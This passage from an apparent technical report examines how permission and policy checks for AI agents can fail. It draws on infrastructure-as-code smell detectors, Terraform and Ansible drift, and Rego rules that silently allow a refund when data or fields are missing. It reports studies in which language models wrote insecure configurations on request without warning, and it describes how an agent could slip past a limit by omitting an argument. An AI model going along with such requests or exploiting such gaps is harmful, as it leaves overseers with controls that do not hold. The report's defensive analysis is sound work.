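| GLITCH | 42 / 94 | 74 / 98 | 60 / 73 |
| Grok-4 with GLITCH's rules in the prompt | 72 / 79 | 83 / 91 | 67 / 64 |
| IntelliSA | 85 / 85 | 95 / 82 | 88 / 68 |

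IntelliSA runs GLITCH, then uses a small language model to discard false alarms for the four smells where GLITCH is least precise. Mei and Fu trained the small model on about 1,800 warnings that a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, had labelled as true or false. The small model can only remove warnings, so it can't recover anything that GLITCH missed, and it sometimes removes a correct warning. For hard-coded secrets, 79% of IntelliSA's warnings are correct, but it finds only 51% of the secrets.

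All these scores depend on the disputed labels, so differences of a few points between detectors mean little. The rise from GLITCH's 42% to 85% on Puppet, however, is too large to dismiss.

### Language models as reviewers and authors

Researchers have also asked language models to find smells directly. They usually report the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) and is high only if both are high.

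Li and colleagues tested models on 148 scripts containing 229 smells. They had GPT-4 write instructions for recreating each script, at varying levels of detail. They measured whether the models recognised the smells while writing code and while inspecting it. The March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 0.42 to 0.59. CodeLlama, an open model for programming, scored at most 0.30 before training on examples of smells and 0.77 to 0.86 afterwards. The test favours smells that simple rules can find, because the scripts were selected by GLITCH.

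*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 430 real Ansible and Puppet files from GitHub, 341 of which contained a smell. With a general prompt to act as a security expert and analyse the code "from a security perspective", GPT-4o found 42% of the smells and Gemini 51%. A guided prompt had the models identify the tool, list the smells that could occur in it, and then check the code and comments against that list. With this prompt, GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 0.58 to 0.89 and Gemini's from 0.66 to 0.74.

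About nine in ten of GPT-4o's extra detections were hard-coded secrets or suspicious comments. The guided prompt explicitly mentions comments, and GPT-4o's detection rate for suspicious comments in Ansible files rose from 12% to 98%. GPT-4o performed worse with the guided prompt on administrator by default, the smell closest to an agent's permissions. In the Ansible files, it found one of the five cases, and only about 7% of its warnings for that smell were correct. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the results differ greatly between smells, which the overall score doesn't show.

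Firouzi and colleagues also had the two models write code for 89 scenarios. They based the scenarios on insecure patterns from GitHub and worded them to elicit a smell without calling it insecure, for example by asking for passwords encrypted with SHA-1. For each model, 7% of the scripts were free of smells. GPT-4o produced insecure code without a warning in 75% of cases and Gemini in 56%. When the request included the word "secure", the share of secure scripts rose to 17% for GPT-4o but barely changed for Gemini, at 8%. In one such case, the user supplied a script with signature checks disabled and asked for a secure version, but GPT-4o left the checks disabled.

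The scenarios asked for the insecure feature, so the 7% is better read as a measure of how often a model goes along with such a request, not of how often models write insecure code in ordinary use. The models in these experiments are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well push back more. The risk for agents is that a user who is tired of approval prompts may ask the model to write a rule that allows everything, and a compliant model will write it.

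### What a checker could find in a permission file

A smell checker for agent permissions should work well when the whole problem is visible in the text. IntelliSA made no mistakes on the 14 unrestricted addresses in its test set, since 0.0.0.0 looks much the same in every script. Rules that allow every tool or every web address, unencrypted addresses, and files with no default rule would be about as easy to find. Tokens are harder to detect because a real one can look like a placeholder.

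An agent's permission file doesn't show what the agent is for. Reis and colleagues point out that a mail server has to listen on 0.0.0.0 to receive mail, while a database server shouldn't. Similarly, a research agent may need `fetch("*")`, but an agent that pays refunds almost certainly doesn't. To tell the two apart, the checker would also need a description of the agent's task.

A narrow rule can also grant more than it appears to. Suppose a file allows only `shell("make test")`, which runs a project's tests. The commands that `make test` runs are defined in another file, and an agent that can edit that file can run any command. Conversely, a broad allow rule may be harmless because the organisation's central file denies the dangerous cases, and a checker that reads only the project's file would raise a false alarm. The file's text also cannot show whether the harness has loaded it.

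False alarms could be worse for permission files than for infrastructure code. Of GLITCH's 153 false alarms, 59 were in code that sets users' privileges, and a permission file contains little else. This is only suggestive, since Masoumzadeh and colleagues don't report how much of the code sets privileges. Project owners' judgments put SLIC's precision at 28%. At that rate, a reviewer dismisses between two and three false warnings for every real one, and may start dismissing the real ones as well. InfraSecure's remedy would carry over easily to permission files. A team could switch off individual checks and keep a list of exceptions. The research agent's `fetch("*")` would then raise a warning only once, while the same line in the refund agent's file would still raise one.

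## Drift between the declared and the running cloud

Checking a configuration file for defects and smells can't reveal drift. In the simplified port 22 example, the next Terraform plan showed the manual change and proposed to undo it. With real firewall rules, whether a plan does this depends on how the file declares them.

### An emergency change to a firewall

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a database on AWS. The database's firewall, which AWS calls a security group, allows connections only from the shop's servers, whose addresses are in the range 10.0.1.0/24.

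1. At first the file and the firewall agree. Each has one rule, which admits 10.0.1.0/24.
2. One night the servers fail. Their replacements start up at addresses outside the range and can't reach the database. An engineer opens AWS's web console and admits 0.0.0.0/0, which means every address on the internet. The shop works again.
3. Nobody updates the file, so it still has one rule while the firewall has two.
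4. In the morning, an automated job runs Terraform with the old file.

If the job removes the second rule, the replacement servers lose their access and the shop goes down again. If the job leaves the rule alone, the shop keeps working but the database stays open to the internet.

The outcome depends on whether the tool treats the file as a complete list. A Terraform author can write firewall rules inline in the security group's declaration or declare each rule as a separate resource. *The Difficulty of Managing AWS Security Groups with Terraform* (Grodberg, 2022) explains that with inline rules, Terraform tries to remove any rule that isn't in the list. With separate rules, Terraform checks only the ones it already has on record, and since the original rule still exists, it changes nothing.

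With inline rules, Terraform removes every rule in force that is not declared. With separate rules, it removes only the undeclared rules that it has on record as its own, so the emergency rule, which is not on record, stays in place.

| How the rules are declared | What happens to the emergency rule |
|---|---|
| Terraform, inline | Removed |
| Terraform, separate resources | Stays |
| Terraform, separate resources plus an "exclusive" resource | Removed |
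| Ansible, `purge_rules: true` (the default) | Removed |
| Ansible, `purge_rules: false` | Stays |

Authors use separate rules because inline ones can't express some arrangements. If two security groups each admit traffic from the other, their inline declarations refer to each other, and Terraform stops with a cycle error. The forum post *Discussion of AWS Security Group Rules for absolute management* quotes a developer explaining that separate rules solve this problem and that drift detection had a lower priority than reliable provisioning. HashiCorp's design note *exclusive relationship management resources* later proposed a remedy, resources that remove whatever the configuration doesn't list. Pulumi (2026) documents the version of these resources for firewall rules. Ansible's *ec2 group module* describes a single setting that offers the same choice.

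A user can easily miss the difference. In *Discrepancy in terraform remote state file (S3)*, Khan described a security group with five rules to which a program had added another. The normal plan didn't show the addition, but a refresh-only plan, which compares Terraform's records with the real system, did. A reply explained that a normal plan omits outside changes that give Terraform nothing to do. A plan can therefore report "No changes" even when something outside Terraform has changed the system.

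A team that wants to keep an emergency change has to add it to the configuration file. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift*, the user replaces a server's security group by hand, which opens port 8080 but cuts off remote login. Applying a refresh-only plan records the replacement in Terraform's state file but doesn't change the configuration, so the next normal run would still try to undo it. To keep the new group, the user declares it in the configuration and then imports it, which links the declaration to the existing group. Without the import, Terraform would try to create a rule that already exists, and AWS would reject it as a duplicate. HashiCorp's *AWS A duplicate Security Group rule was found* lists importing as a fix for that error.

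### Why engineers bypass the file

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, interviewed people at a major cloud provider and described three situations in which engineers make valid changes outside the file. During an incident, they use whatever tool is fastest. When tuning performance, they may try many settings, and clicking a button is easier than editing and deploying code for every trial. While debugging, they turn on logging, tracing or temporary dashboards. In all three cases, drift begins when nobody copies the result back into the file. Yang and colleagues call these situations representative but don't report how common each is.

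An anecdote in The Chief I/O's *AWS Security Group Rules* closely resembles the shop's emergency. An engineer needed to change one value in a customer's database and wanted to avoid the secure network, the VPN and the smartcard login. He opened the database's firewall to the office's IP address, fixed the problem, and forgot to remove the rule. He had expected to remember it because Terraform managed all the company's security groups.

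Drift can also occur without anyone taking a shortcut. Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026), in *RIVA*, point out that a fault in a cloud service could leave a new server without its security group while Terraform reports success. Automatic software updates can change settings later. Drift is probably common, though the evidence is thin. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, cites a report that two-thirds of organisations experience measurable drift every week, but the report comes from Firefly, a company that sells drift tools.

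### Writing changes back into the file

Yang and colleagues built NSync, a system in which a language-model agent starts from the cloud provider's activity log and updates the configuration file to match the cloud. Every change goes through the cloud's programming interface, whether an engineer makes it with Terraform, a script or the web console. AWS records these calls in its CloudTrail service, so the log also covers resources that Terraform does not track.

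Most events in the log are irrelevant. In the largest test project, the average log had about 3,736 events, of which fewer than eight changed anything. NSync first discards calls that only read data, along with repeated attempts. A language model then labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. Call names can be misleading. For example, `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress`, the call that opened the shop's database, sounds as though it creates something, but it updates an existing security group.

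NSync next groups the calls by resource and keeps only the lasting effect. If an engineer attaches a disk, detaches it and attaches it again, one attachment remains. The agent then edits the Terraform files. Applying an edit to test it would change the live system, so the agent checks a read-only report of the remaining differences and revises its edits until the report shows none. A second tool makes the agent review its edits for unnecessary changes. After a successful run, the agent can save what it learned about the project for next time.

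For the evaluation, Yang and colleagues created 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects of 47 to 1,930 resources. They took most of the scenarios from AWS's operating procedures. For each case, a language model wrote a changed configuration, which they deployed from a separate workspace so that the original workspace had no record of it. The changed configuration also supplied the correct answer.

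| | NSync | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 80% | 49% |
| At least one of three attempts correct | 97% | 71% |
| Tokens used per case, on average | 0.47 million | 0.69 million |

The 97% would be hard to match in practice because it relies on knowing the answer to pick out the correct attempt. An engineer with three different patches would have to work out which one was right. With a single attempt, which is closer to ordinary use, one patch in five was wrong. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model by late 2026, so a current model might do better.

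Much of the gain came from the report of remaining differences. On one project, removing that report cut the three-attempt score from 98% to 60%, close to the general-purpose agent's 57%. The general-purpose agent relied on ordinary Terraform plans and sometimes concluded that the solution was to apply the old file.

The tests covered only Terraform on AWS. The researchers also injected the drift by applying a finished configuration, so the logs may have been tidier than those from a real emergency, in which an engineer tries several things before one works.

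NSync also treats every change as one the team wants to keep. Its patch would add the shop's 0.0.0.0/0 rule to the file, and if the team accepted the patch, later runs would treat the open database as correct. If somebody then closed the opening by hand, Terraform could reopen it. Yang and colleagues leave the choice between keeping and reverting a change to future work. The patch does at least show the opening to a reviewer, which the separate-rules setup never does.

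### When the comparison itself is wrong

All of this relies on the tool reading the real system correctly. *State Reconciliation Defects in Infrastructure as Code* (Hassan, Salvador and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where it didn't. State reconciliation means finding out which machines to manage, determining their current state, and changing whatever differs from the script. The paper identifies 5,110 defects in this process, drawn from 53,195 commits and 31,505 issue reports for Ansible's own code.

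| Category | Defects | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 1,866 | 36.5% | Ansible mishandles the machines and services it manages. |
| State inquiry | 1,020 | 20.0% | It misjudges a resource's state or gets addresses and routes wrong. |
| Type | 690 | 13.5% | It treats a value as the wrong type, such as text instead of true or false. |
| State regulation | 659 | 12.9% | It makes a mistake while carrying out changes. |
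| Security | 476 | 9.3% | It exposes secrets, restricts access incorrectly or lets two processes use a file at once. |
| Conditional | 184 | 3.6% | It tests the wrong condition. |
| Idempotence | 179 | 3.5% | Repeated runs have different results. |
| Auxiliary | 36 | 0.7% | An add-on mishandles an event. |

In one inventory defect, Ansible made only one request for the list of a customer's Amazon load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. A single reply could hold only 400, so for a customer with more, Ansible would have compared the script with an incomplete list. In a state inquiry defect, Ansible used the wrong call and treated a virtual machine as permanently deleted. Such errors can hide real drift or make the tool "repair" something that was fine.

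The table doesn't show how often that happens. Inventory is a broad category, and one of its defects only slowed Ansible down by storing unnecessary data. The subcategory closest to the problem is state inference, in which Ansible fails to determine a resource's state or gets it wrong. It has 562 defects, or 11% of the total. People also noticed these defects over many years of a large project's history, so we can infer little from them about the chance that any particular run is wrong.

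Selecting the defects required considerable judgment. When two raters first decided which defects concerned state reconciliation, their agreement was only 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.93 after the first rater gave the second more context, and Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that one rater may have influenced the other.

To find new defects, they also had GPT-3.5 write 3,799 Ansible scripts based on the categories. Running the scripts produced 211 crashes. The researchers reported nine of these as new defects, and Ansible's developers accepted seven. Because the method detected only crashes, it couldn't find a comparison that finishes normally but gives the wrong answer.

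### Ranking alerts and cross-checking tools

Even a correct comparison can produce too many alerts. Bhagvanthakur's tool, tfdrift, sorts the changes Terraform finds into four severity levels. Changes to firewall rules and access policies are critical, changes to settings such as database versions and encryption are high, and changes to labels and descriptions are low. Any change that no rule covers is medium. The rules match on the resource type and the name of the changed setting, and teams can edit them.

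Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes in an AWS test environment with 847 resources. Showing only changes ranked high or critical reduced the alerts from 62 to 17, a cut of 73%. The paper reports that this kept 94% of the security-relevant changes, but it kept seven of eight, or 87.5%. The filter missed a change to the software version that a cloud function runs on because it had ranked that change as medium. With only eight security-relevant changes, Bhagvanthakur treats the result as a rough indication.

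The 73% reduction depends heavily on the mix of changes. Of the 62 changes, 34 were automatic capacity changes and nine were metadata changes, so dropping those two kinds alone would have cut the alerts by 69%. A company with fewer routine changes would see a smaller reduction.

The filter also can't rank a change that Terraform doesn't report, and it doesn't look at the new value, so opening a database to the internet and closing it again would get the same level. Scans initially failed on 80% of the workspaces because files with their settings were missing. An automatic search for these files raised the success rate to 85%. The remaining 15% would produce no drift alerts, so on a dashboard they could appear to have no drift.

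RIVA, built by Abuzakuk and colleagues, is designed to handle wrong answers from checking tools. One agent decides which property to verify, and another runs the tools. The first can't reach a conclusion until the second has checked the property with *K* different tools, normally two. For example, if the usual command for fetching a program's logs returns nothing, the second agent could connect to the machine and read the log files directly.

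Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a set of tasks that involve detecting and diagnosing faults in cloud software. They simulated a broken tool by making either the log tool or the metrics tool return empty text. The figures are average success rates in per cent.

| Agent | All tools correct | Log tool broken | Metrics tool broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single agent | 28.0 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
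| RIVA, one tool per property | 27.7 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| RIVA, two tools per property | 43.8 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| RIVA, three tools per property | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary agent barely got worse with broken tools, so RIVA had little accuracy to recover, although the paper's summary describes the rise from 27.3% to 50.0% with faulty tools as a recovery. RIVA with two tools scored higher when one was broken than when all were correct, which suggests that the tests are noisy or that less data sometimes makes a task easier. Requiring a second check seems to matter more than using two agents, since two agents with one tool per property do no better than one agent (second row). Abuzakuk and colleagues, however, credit most of the improvement to the use of two agents.

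With three tools, RIVA never reached a conclusion, because the benchmark didn't offer three ways to check the same thing. Empty output is also easier to spot than a plausible wrong answer. The benchmark measures general fault diagnosis, which is only loosely related to comparing a system with its declaration.

Cross-checking works only if the tools fail independently. If two tools are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If they rely on the same faulty data, both can be wrong 10% of the time. Abuzakuk and colleagues give the example of `ping_node`, a tool that looks up a machine's address in a table and tests whether it responds. After a network change, the address may belong to another device, and the tool will report that the original machine is healthy. A second tool that uses the same table would make the same mistake.

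### What could drift around an agent's rules

A harness usually reads its permission rules directly from the file, so the rules in force are less likely to drift from the written ones than a firewall's are. The things the rules refer to can still change. The studies above cover cloud infrastructure, and applying them to agent guardrails is an inference.

An agent's live credentials could grant more access than the team declared. Suppose a harness allows the refund agent to run any database query, on the assumption that its login can only read. During an incident, an engineer gives that login administrator rights and forgets to remove them. The permission file is unchanged and the harness applies it correctly, but a query that deletes orders now succeeds. Manual access changes are well known in cloud systems, as the firewall cases show, and the same can happen to an agent's login. To catch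 such a change, a checker has to list everything the login can do and compare that with what the team declared. A checker that only confirms the declared rights are present would report no problem, just as Terraform does with separate firewall rules.

A tool could also change its behaviour under the same name. A rule that allows `ping_node` will keep matching after the address table goes out of date or an update makes the tool do something else. Infrastructure software provides some evidence for this. Ansible's module for installing Jenkins plugins kept its name in version 2.5 but stopped accepting an option called `params`, because the option bypassed Ansible's normal handling of settings and could expose passwords in logs. That change made the tool safer and produced an explicit error, but a change that widened a tool's powers might produce none. The `ping_node` case is a hypothetical example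 from Abuzakuk and colleagues, and extending it to a permission rule is an inference.

Temporary exceptions are the closest parallel to the emergency firewall rule. A developer whose agent can't finish an urgent release might add a rule that allows every shell command, intending to delete it the next day. Some harnesses also save a user's approval as a lasting rule. The interviews by Yang and colleagues support the general pattern of urgent changes that nobody follows up, but they concerned cloud engineers, so applying it to agents is again an inference. An exception in a shared, versioned file leaves a record that a reviewer can find, and the team can give it an expiry date, but one in a developer's local settings could last as long as the forgotten firewall rule.

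## Rego: policies that compile and silently fail to apply

A rule can be in force exactly as written and still not affect a request it was meant to stop. Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent (OPA), is prone to this silent failure because its rules can be undefined as well as true or false.

The company Styra created OPA. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source cloud software, accepted OPA as a project in 2018 and granted it the foundation's highest status in 2021, according to heise online's *Apple acquires developer of the Open Policy Agent*. Netflix and Goldman Sachs use it. In August 2025 its creators joined Apple, which relies on OPA to authorise access to its cloud services, as they announced in *Note from Teemu, Tim, and Torin to the Open Policy Agent community*.

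### How a rule becomes undefined

Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, the official manual for Rego, gives the basic form of a rule as "rule-name IS value IF body". The body is a list of conditions. If OPA finds values for the variables that make every condition true, the rule gets its value. Otherwise, the rule is undefined.

A reference to a missing field is undefined too, and so is any comparison that uses it. If a request has no country, the condition `input.country != "US"` fails, and the rule fails with it. In Python, reading a missing field this way would normally raise an error, and in JavaScript the comparison would be true.

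Suppose the shop from the refund example keeps each employee's limit in a table. John has just joined, and nobody has added a row for him. The shop's rule denies any refund above the employee's limit:

```
deny contains msg if {
  limit := data.limits[input.user]
  input.amount > limit
  msg := sprintf("%v is over the limit of %v", [input.amount, limit])
}
```

An agent working under John's login now proposes a refund of $900.

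1. The gateway sends OPA the input `{"user": "john", "amount": 900}`.
2. OPA looks up `data.limits["john"]`. There is no such row, so the reference is undefined.
3. `limit` gets no value, so the first condition fails and there is nothing to compare 900 with.
4. With one condition unmet, the rule adds no message to `deny`.
5. OPA returns an empty list, just as it would if John's limit were $1,000.
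6. The gateway pays whenever the list is empty, so the $900 goes out.

Nothing in this sequence produces an error. The compiler accepts the file because the rule is valid and the missing row is a gap in the data. Gatekeeper's fail-open setting, described earlier, has no effect here because the engine is running and responding.

### The same limit as a permission

The shop could instead write the limit as a permission:

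```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.amount <= data.limits[input.user]
}
```

John's limit is still missing, so the body of this rule also fails. But now the default applies, so OPA returns `false` and the gateway blocks the refund.

The first rule denies a payment when the amount is above the limit, and the second allows a payment when the amount is at or below the limit. When both numbers exist, exactly one of these conditions is true, so the two versions make the same decisions. If the limit is missing, neither condition is true. A gateway that pays unless a rule denies the payment will then pay, while a gateway that pays only if a rule allows the payment will not.

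The result also depends on how the gateway reads OPA's response. When a decision is undefined, OPA still returns the ordinary success code, 200, but leaves out the `result` field, according to Open Policy Agent's *Integrating OPA*. For John's $900 the possibilities are:

| Form of the rule | OPA's response | The gateway pays | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `deny contains msg if` | `{"result": []}` | if the list is empty | Paid |
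| `deny if`, no default | `{}` | unless the result is true | Paid |
| `allow if`, no default | `{}` | unless the result is false | Paid |
| `allow if`, no default | `{}` | only if the result is true | Blocked |
| `allow if`, default false | `{"result": false}` | under either of the last two tests | Blocked |

In the third row, one careless line in the gateway makes the permission fail open, and adding the default protects against that. Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference* also describes an older address for webhooks, where an undefined decision returns a 404 error. A team that moves its gateway from one address to the other could therefore change what happens to John's refund without editing the policy.

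A mistake in the gateway can make every field disappear. OPA expects the request's data inside a wrapper named `input`. In *Warn when input attributes is missing in /v1/data body*, anderseknert (2022) reported that new users sometimes leave the wrapper out. OPA then evaluated the policy with no input and returned an empty response unless the policy's author had set a default. He proposed adding a warning to the response, and a later code change closed the issue. Under the shop's deny rule, a missing wrapper would let every refund through.

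Agents may omit fields more often than ordinary software does, since a language model writes the arguments afresh for every call, though this is an inference. If the refund tool pays back the whole order when a call gives no amount, John's agent could refund a $900 order by leaving the amount out, because the deny rule would have no amount to compare. Claude Code's rules about tool parameters have the same gap.

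### When a permission fails open and a denial holds

A default of false applies only when a rule is undefined, and negation can make a rule true when data is missing. A shop might write `allow if not data.suspended[input.user]` so that any employee who isn't suspended can pay refunds. If the table of suspended employees fails to load, the lookup is undefined, `not` makes the condition true, and every employee can pay refunds.

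An allow rule can also be defined but wrong. Open Policy Agent describes a common mistake in a rule meant to confirm that no app is called "bitcoin-miner". The rule checks that an app's name differs from "bitcoin-miner", but in Rego that condition is true if at least one app has a different name, so a single harmless app satisfies it. A refund agent that submits payments in batches could have the same problem. If the rule looks for a refund of $500 or less, one $20 refund would get the whole batch approved. Rego's `every` keyword requires all items to meet a condition.

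Negation can likewise make a denial safe. The shop could keep its deny rule and add a second one:

```
deny contains "no limit on record" if not data.limits[input.user]
```

The lookup is undefined for John, so the `not` expression is true and OPA returns a denial. This works only if the author foresees the gap, whereas the default of false also blocks requests in gaps nobody foresaw.

Another option is a fallback value. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* has a spending rule that gives anyone without an entry in a table of exceptions a maximum of 1,000. This removes the undefined result, but it also permits spending up to 1,000, so John's $900 would pass. A fallback of 0 would block it, but any fallback applies only if the request contains everything the lookup needs. If the request has no role, OPA stops before it calls the function that supplies the fallback, and the result is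 still undefined.

Permissions have drawbacks. John can't refund even $20 until somebody adds his limit, and for some purposes a complete list of what is acceptable would be too long to write. For example, a cluster's owner can easily forbid containers from unknown registries, but could hardly list every acceptable configuration. Still, John will probably complain the same day, and then somebody will find the missing row.

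### Typing errors, messages and failed conversions

A typo, like missing data, can make a rule fail to deny a request. The manual includes a rule that should reject container images from outside a company's own registry, but it refers to `input.request.kind.kinds` instead of `input.request.kind.kind`. When OPA evaluated the rule against a request with two forbidden images, it returned an empty result.

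A schema, which is a file that lists the fields a request may have, can catch this error. With one loaded, OPA rejects the policy, points to `kinds` and suggests `kind` or `version`. A schema wouldn't have helped John, because OPA compares the rule with the schema and leaves users to check that the actual data is complete.

The schema check can also silently fail to run. OPA ignores schemas in separate files unless somebody passes the `--schema` option. An author can attach a schema to particular rules, but only in a comment block that starts with `# METADATA`. One of the manual's examples misspells this as `# METADTA`, which OPA would treat as an ordinary comment.

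A missing value in an error message can also cancel a denial. In another of the manual's examples, a rule rejects users whose location isn't on an approved list, and its message includes the username. When a request has no username, the `sprintf` function can't build the message, so the whole rule becomes undefined and the denial disappears, even though the decision doesn't depend on the username. Newer versions of Rego offer a string template that inserts `<undefined>` for the missing value and keeps the denial.

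Similarly, a built-in function that hits an error returns undefined by default, and evaluation continues. If the shop's rule had to convert the amount from text to a number, an agent that wrote "900 USD" would not be denied. A caller can make OPA treat such errors as fatal, but the gateway then has to treat the resulting error message as a refusal.

Of the 28 people who described their experience of adopting OPA in the *2025 OPA Community Survey*, five complained about the learning curve. One complaint was that error handling is "weird" because one undefined value makes the top rule undefined.

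### What RegoBench counts

*RegoMender* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest collection of Rego defects. Its opening example is a rule requiring every pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, to have the labels `app`, `env` and `owner`. The rule rejects a pod that lacks only `owner` but admits a pod with no labels field at all, because the line that reads the field is then undefined. The repair substitutes an empty set of labels when the field is absent, so all three labels count as missing.

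The RegoBench dataset started from a GitHub search that found 2,847 active repositories with Rego files. Their commit histories contained 54,821 possible repairs. Keeping only commits whose substantive changes were in a single Rego file left 8,643, and removing duplicates and unclear cases left 3,071. Each of these was then checked with two OPA commands, `opa check`, which compiles a policy, and `opa test`, which runs its tests. Keeping only repairs where the old version failed at least one command and the new version passed both left 1,159.

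| Type | Typical symptom | Defects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | The file breaks Rego's syntax. | 348 | 30% |
| Type | A value has the wrong type, or a function gets the wrong number of arguments. | 209 | 18% |
| Semantic | The policy compiles but fails a test. | 196 | 17% |
| Reference | A variable is unsafe, or an import doesn't match. | 162 | 14% |
| Binding | The author used the wrong operator or scope for a variable. | 93 | 8% |
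| Path | A path is missing, or the input has an unexpected shape. | 81 | 7% |
| Rule | Rules conflict, refer to themselves or have faulty defaults. | 70 | 6% |

The table records only 196 defects that passed the compiler and then failed a test. This undercounts test failures, because the table includes only the first error that appeared in each policy, and in 698 cases (60%) fixing that error exposed another kind. In one policy, outdated syntax hid an outdated import, which hid a comparison between a true-or-false value and the text "true". After RegoMender, the automated repair system that Zhang and colleagues built, fixed all three, the tests showed that the policy also had no rule against containers running as root, a failure that is not among the 196.

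Some of the parse errors may not have been errors when the developers wrote them. Zhang and colleagues ran everything on OPA 1.10.1 but chose repositories for their activity between 2020 and mid-2024, when OPA still accepted rules without the word `if`. In the 2025 survey, 15 of 39 people who answered a question about AI tools reported failures, including models that still write rules in the old syntax. The compiler catches that mistake immediately, so it is much less dangerous than a rule that loads and does nothing.

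### The defects that could not enter the dataset

Requiring the old version to fail a check makes the defects reproducible, but it excludes any silent failure that no test covered. The shop's deny rule compiles, so if nobody had written a test for an employee without a limit, the old version would pass both commands and its repair would not be counted.

That last step removed 1,912 of the 3,071 remaining candidates. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many were removed because the old version passed and how many because the new version failed, perhaps because an outside file was missing. An unknown number of the 1,912 could be silent failures that a developer noticed in production and fixed.

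The single-file rule probably excluded other silent failures. Rego developers usually keep tests in a separate file, so if a developer fixed a silent failure and added a test in the same commit, the commit changed two Rego files and was left out of the sample. The 196 defects are therefore mostly ones where a suitable test already existed, and we can't infer from the 17% that silent failures are a small share of Rego defects. Counts of repairs in infrastructure code have a similar bias, but a defect only had to be noticed and fixed to be counted there.

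Some of the defects in RegoBench are serious. Zhang and colleagues traced 132 of them to CVE, the public register of known vulnerabilities, and nearly all of these concern access control or privileges. They also acknowledge that incomplete tests can hide changes in a policy's behaviour. They used a language model to compare their automated repairs with the developers' own, and it classified about 2% of the repairs that passed the tests as having changed what the policy does. The model's classifications differed from those of human experts on 3.3% of a sample, so the true figure could be several times larger or close to zero.

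### Who uses policy as code, and for what

In *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*, Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026) studied how projects use policy as code, not its defects. They collected 28 tools from the first 100 results of a Google search and kept the nine that were open source and made mainly for policies. They found 5,942 GitHub repositories with matching files and kept the 399 that had at least five stars or forks and a latest commit in 2024.

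| Tool | Share of projects | Share of policy files |
|---|---|---|
| Open Policy Agent | 29% | 62% |
| Kyverno | 21% | 16% |
| Pulumi | 20% | 4% |
| Cloud Custodian | 16% | 3% |
| Gatekeeper | 16% | 7% |
| AWS Config | 6% | 3% |
| HashiCorp Sentinel | 5% | 4% |
| Cedar | 4% | 1% |
| Kubewarden | 1% | under 1% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because some projects use several tools, though 85% use only one. OPA's share of the files is so large that its treatment of missing values affects much of the policy code in the sample.

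Much of that code may never protect a working system. Of the 399 projects, 37% are documentation, such as tutorials and demonstrations, and another 32% are reusable libraries and other toolkits. Infrastructure projects account for 17% and applications for 12%. Only seven projects involve machine learning or AI, so the study provides little direct evidence about agents.

Foalem and colleagues labeled 373 randomly chosen files by purpose, with GPT-4o mini suggesting each label and the researchers checking it by hand. The main purpose was security in 65.4% of the files and compliance with standards or company rules in 21.3%. The rest dealt with deployment, automation and costs. One subcategory of security, policies that forbid particular actions, resembles an agent's permission rules. For example, one such policy blocks any command on a deny list from running in a container.

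The study doesn't measure how well projects maintain their policies. Its activity filter requires one commit in 2024 anywhere in the repository, so a project could qualify with policy files that nobody had touched for years. The filters for size, popularity and activity together removed 93% of the repositories, but the paper doesn't report how many of those were abandoned. Its contributor figures don't help much because they conflict. The paper reports that about three-quarters of projects have fewer than ten contributors, but it also reports a median of 15 or more in each of the four largest groups.

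### How often anyone tests a policy

There seems to be no published figure for how often teams test their policies. Neither Foalem and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues counted the repositories that have tests. The nearest comparison is with industrial code in general. *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of company repositories, found no automated tests in 73.7% of them and comprehensive tests in 10.0%, judging by the test files present. Policy authors may test more often, since OPA includes a test command, or less often, since a policy file can look too short to need tests.

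Monitoring could make up for some missing tests, but many users did without it. In Open Policy Agent's (2022) survey of more than 240 users, 36% didn't track OPA's decisions and 39% didn't monitor its status. Practice may have improved since then. A decision log alone would not have exposed John's refund, because the empty list looks the same as the one for a legitimate payment. Somebody would have had to compare the log with the limits table.

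Research on policy testing has mostly concerned XACML, the older access-control standard, according to *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023). One measure of a set of tests is rule coverage, the share of rules that the test requests trigger. Another is the mutant killing ratio, which comes from mutation testing. Researchers plant small errors, called mutants, in a policy and run the tests on each altered version. The ratio is the share of mutants that make a test fail.

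High coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests include the dangerous case. Two tests of the shop's deny rule, for $400 and $900 with a limit of $500, would cover the only rule and make its comparison false once and true once, but neither would test an employee without a limit.

Mutation testing found a related gap in *Text2NGAC* (2026), a system that uses language models to turn written policies into access rules in a format called NGAC. Its developers planted eight kinds of error, 30 of each per dataset. The system's tests were based on sentences in the written policy, so they couldn't detect an added permission that no sentence mentioned. The developers hadn't noticed this when they shipped the checker, and they fixed it after the experiment. A team that tests only its written requirements has the same gap. If the requirement is that John may refund up to $500, tests for $400, $500 and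 $900 will all pass even if somebody has added a rule that lets a temporary account refund anything.

A team therefore also needs tests for requests that its requirements don't mention, such as an unknown user, a missing amount or an empty table. These are short to write, because Rego's `with` keyword replaces the input and the data for a single test:

```
test_no_limit_on_record if {
  count(deny) > 0 with input as {"user": "john", "amount": 900}
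    with data.limits as {}
}
```

The shop's original deny rule fails this test, although it compiles and passes the tests for $400 and $900. With the second deny rule added, the policy passes all three.

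## Policy data that stopped the enforcing service: the outages of 2025

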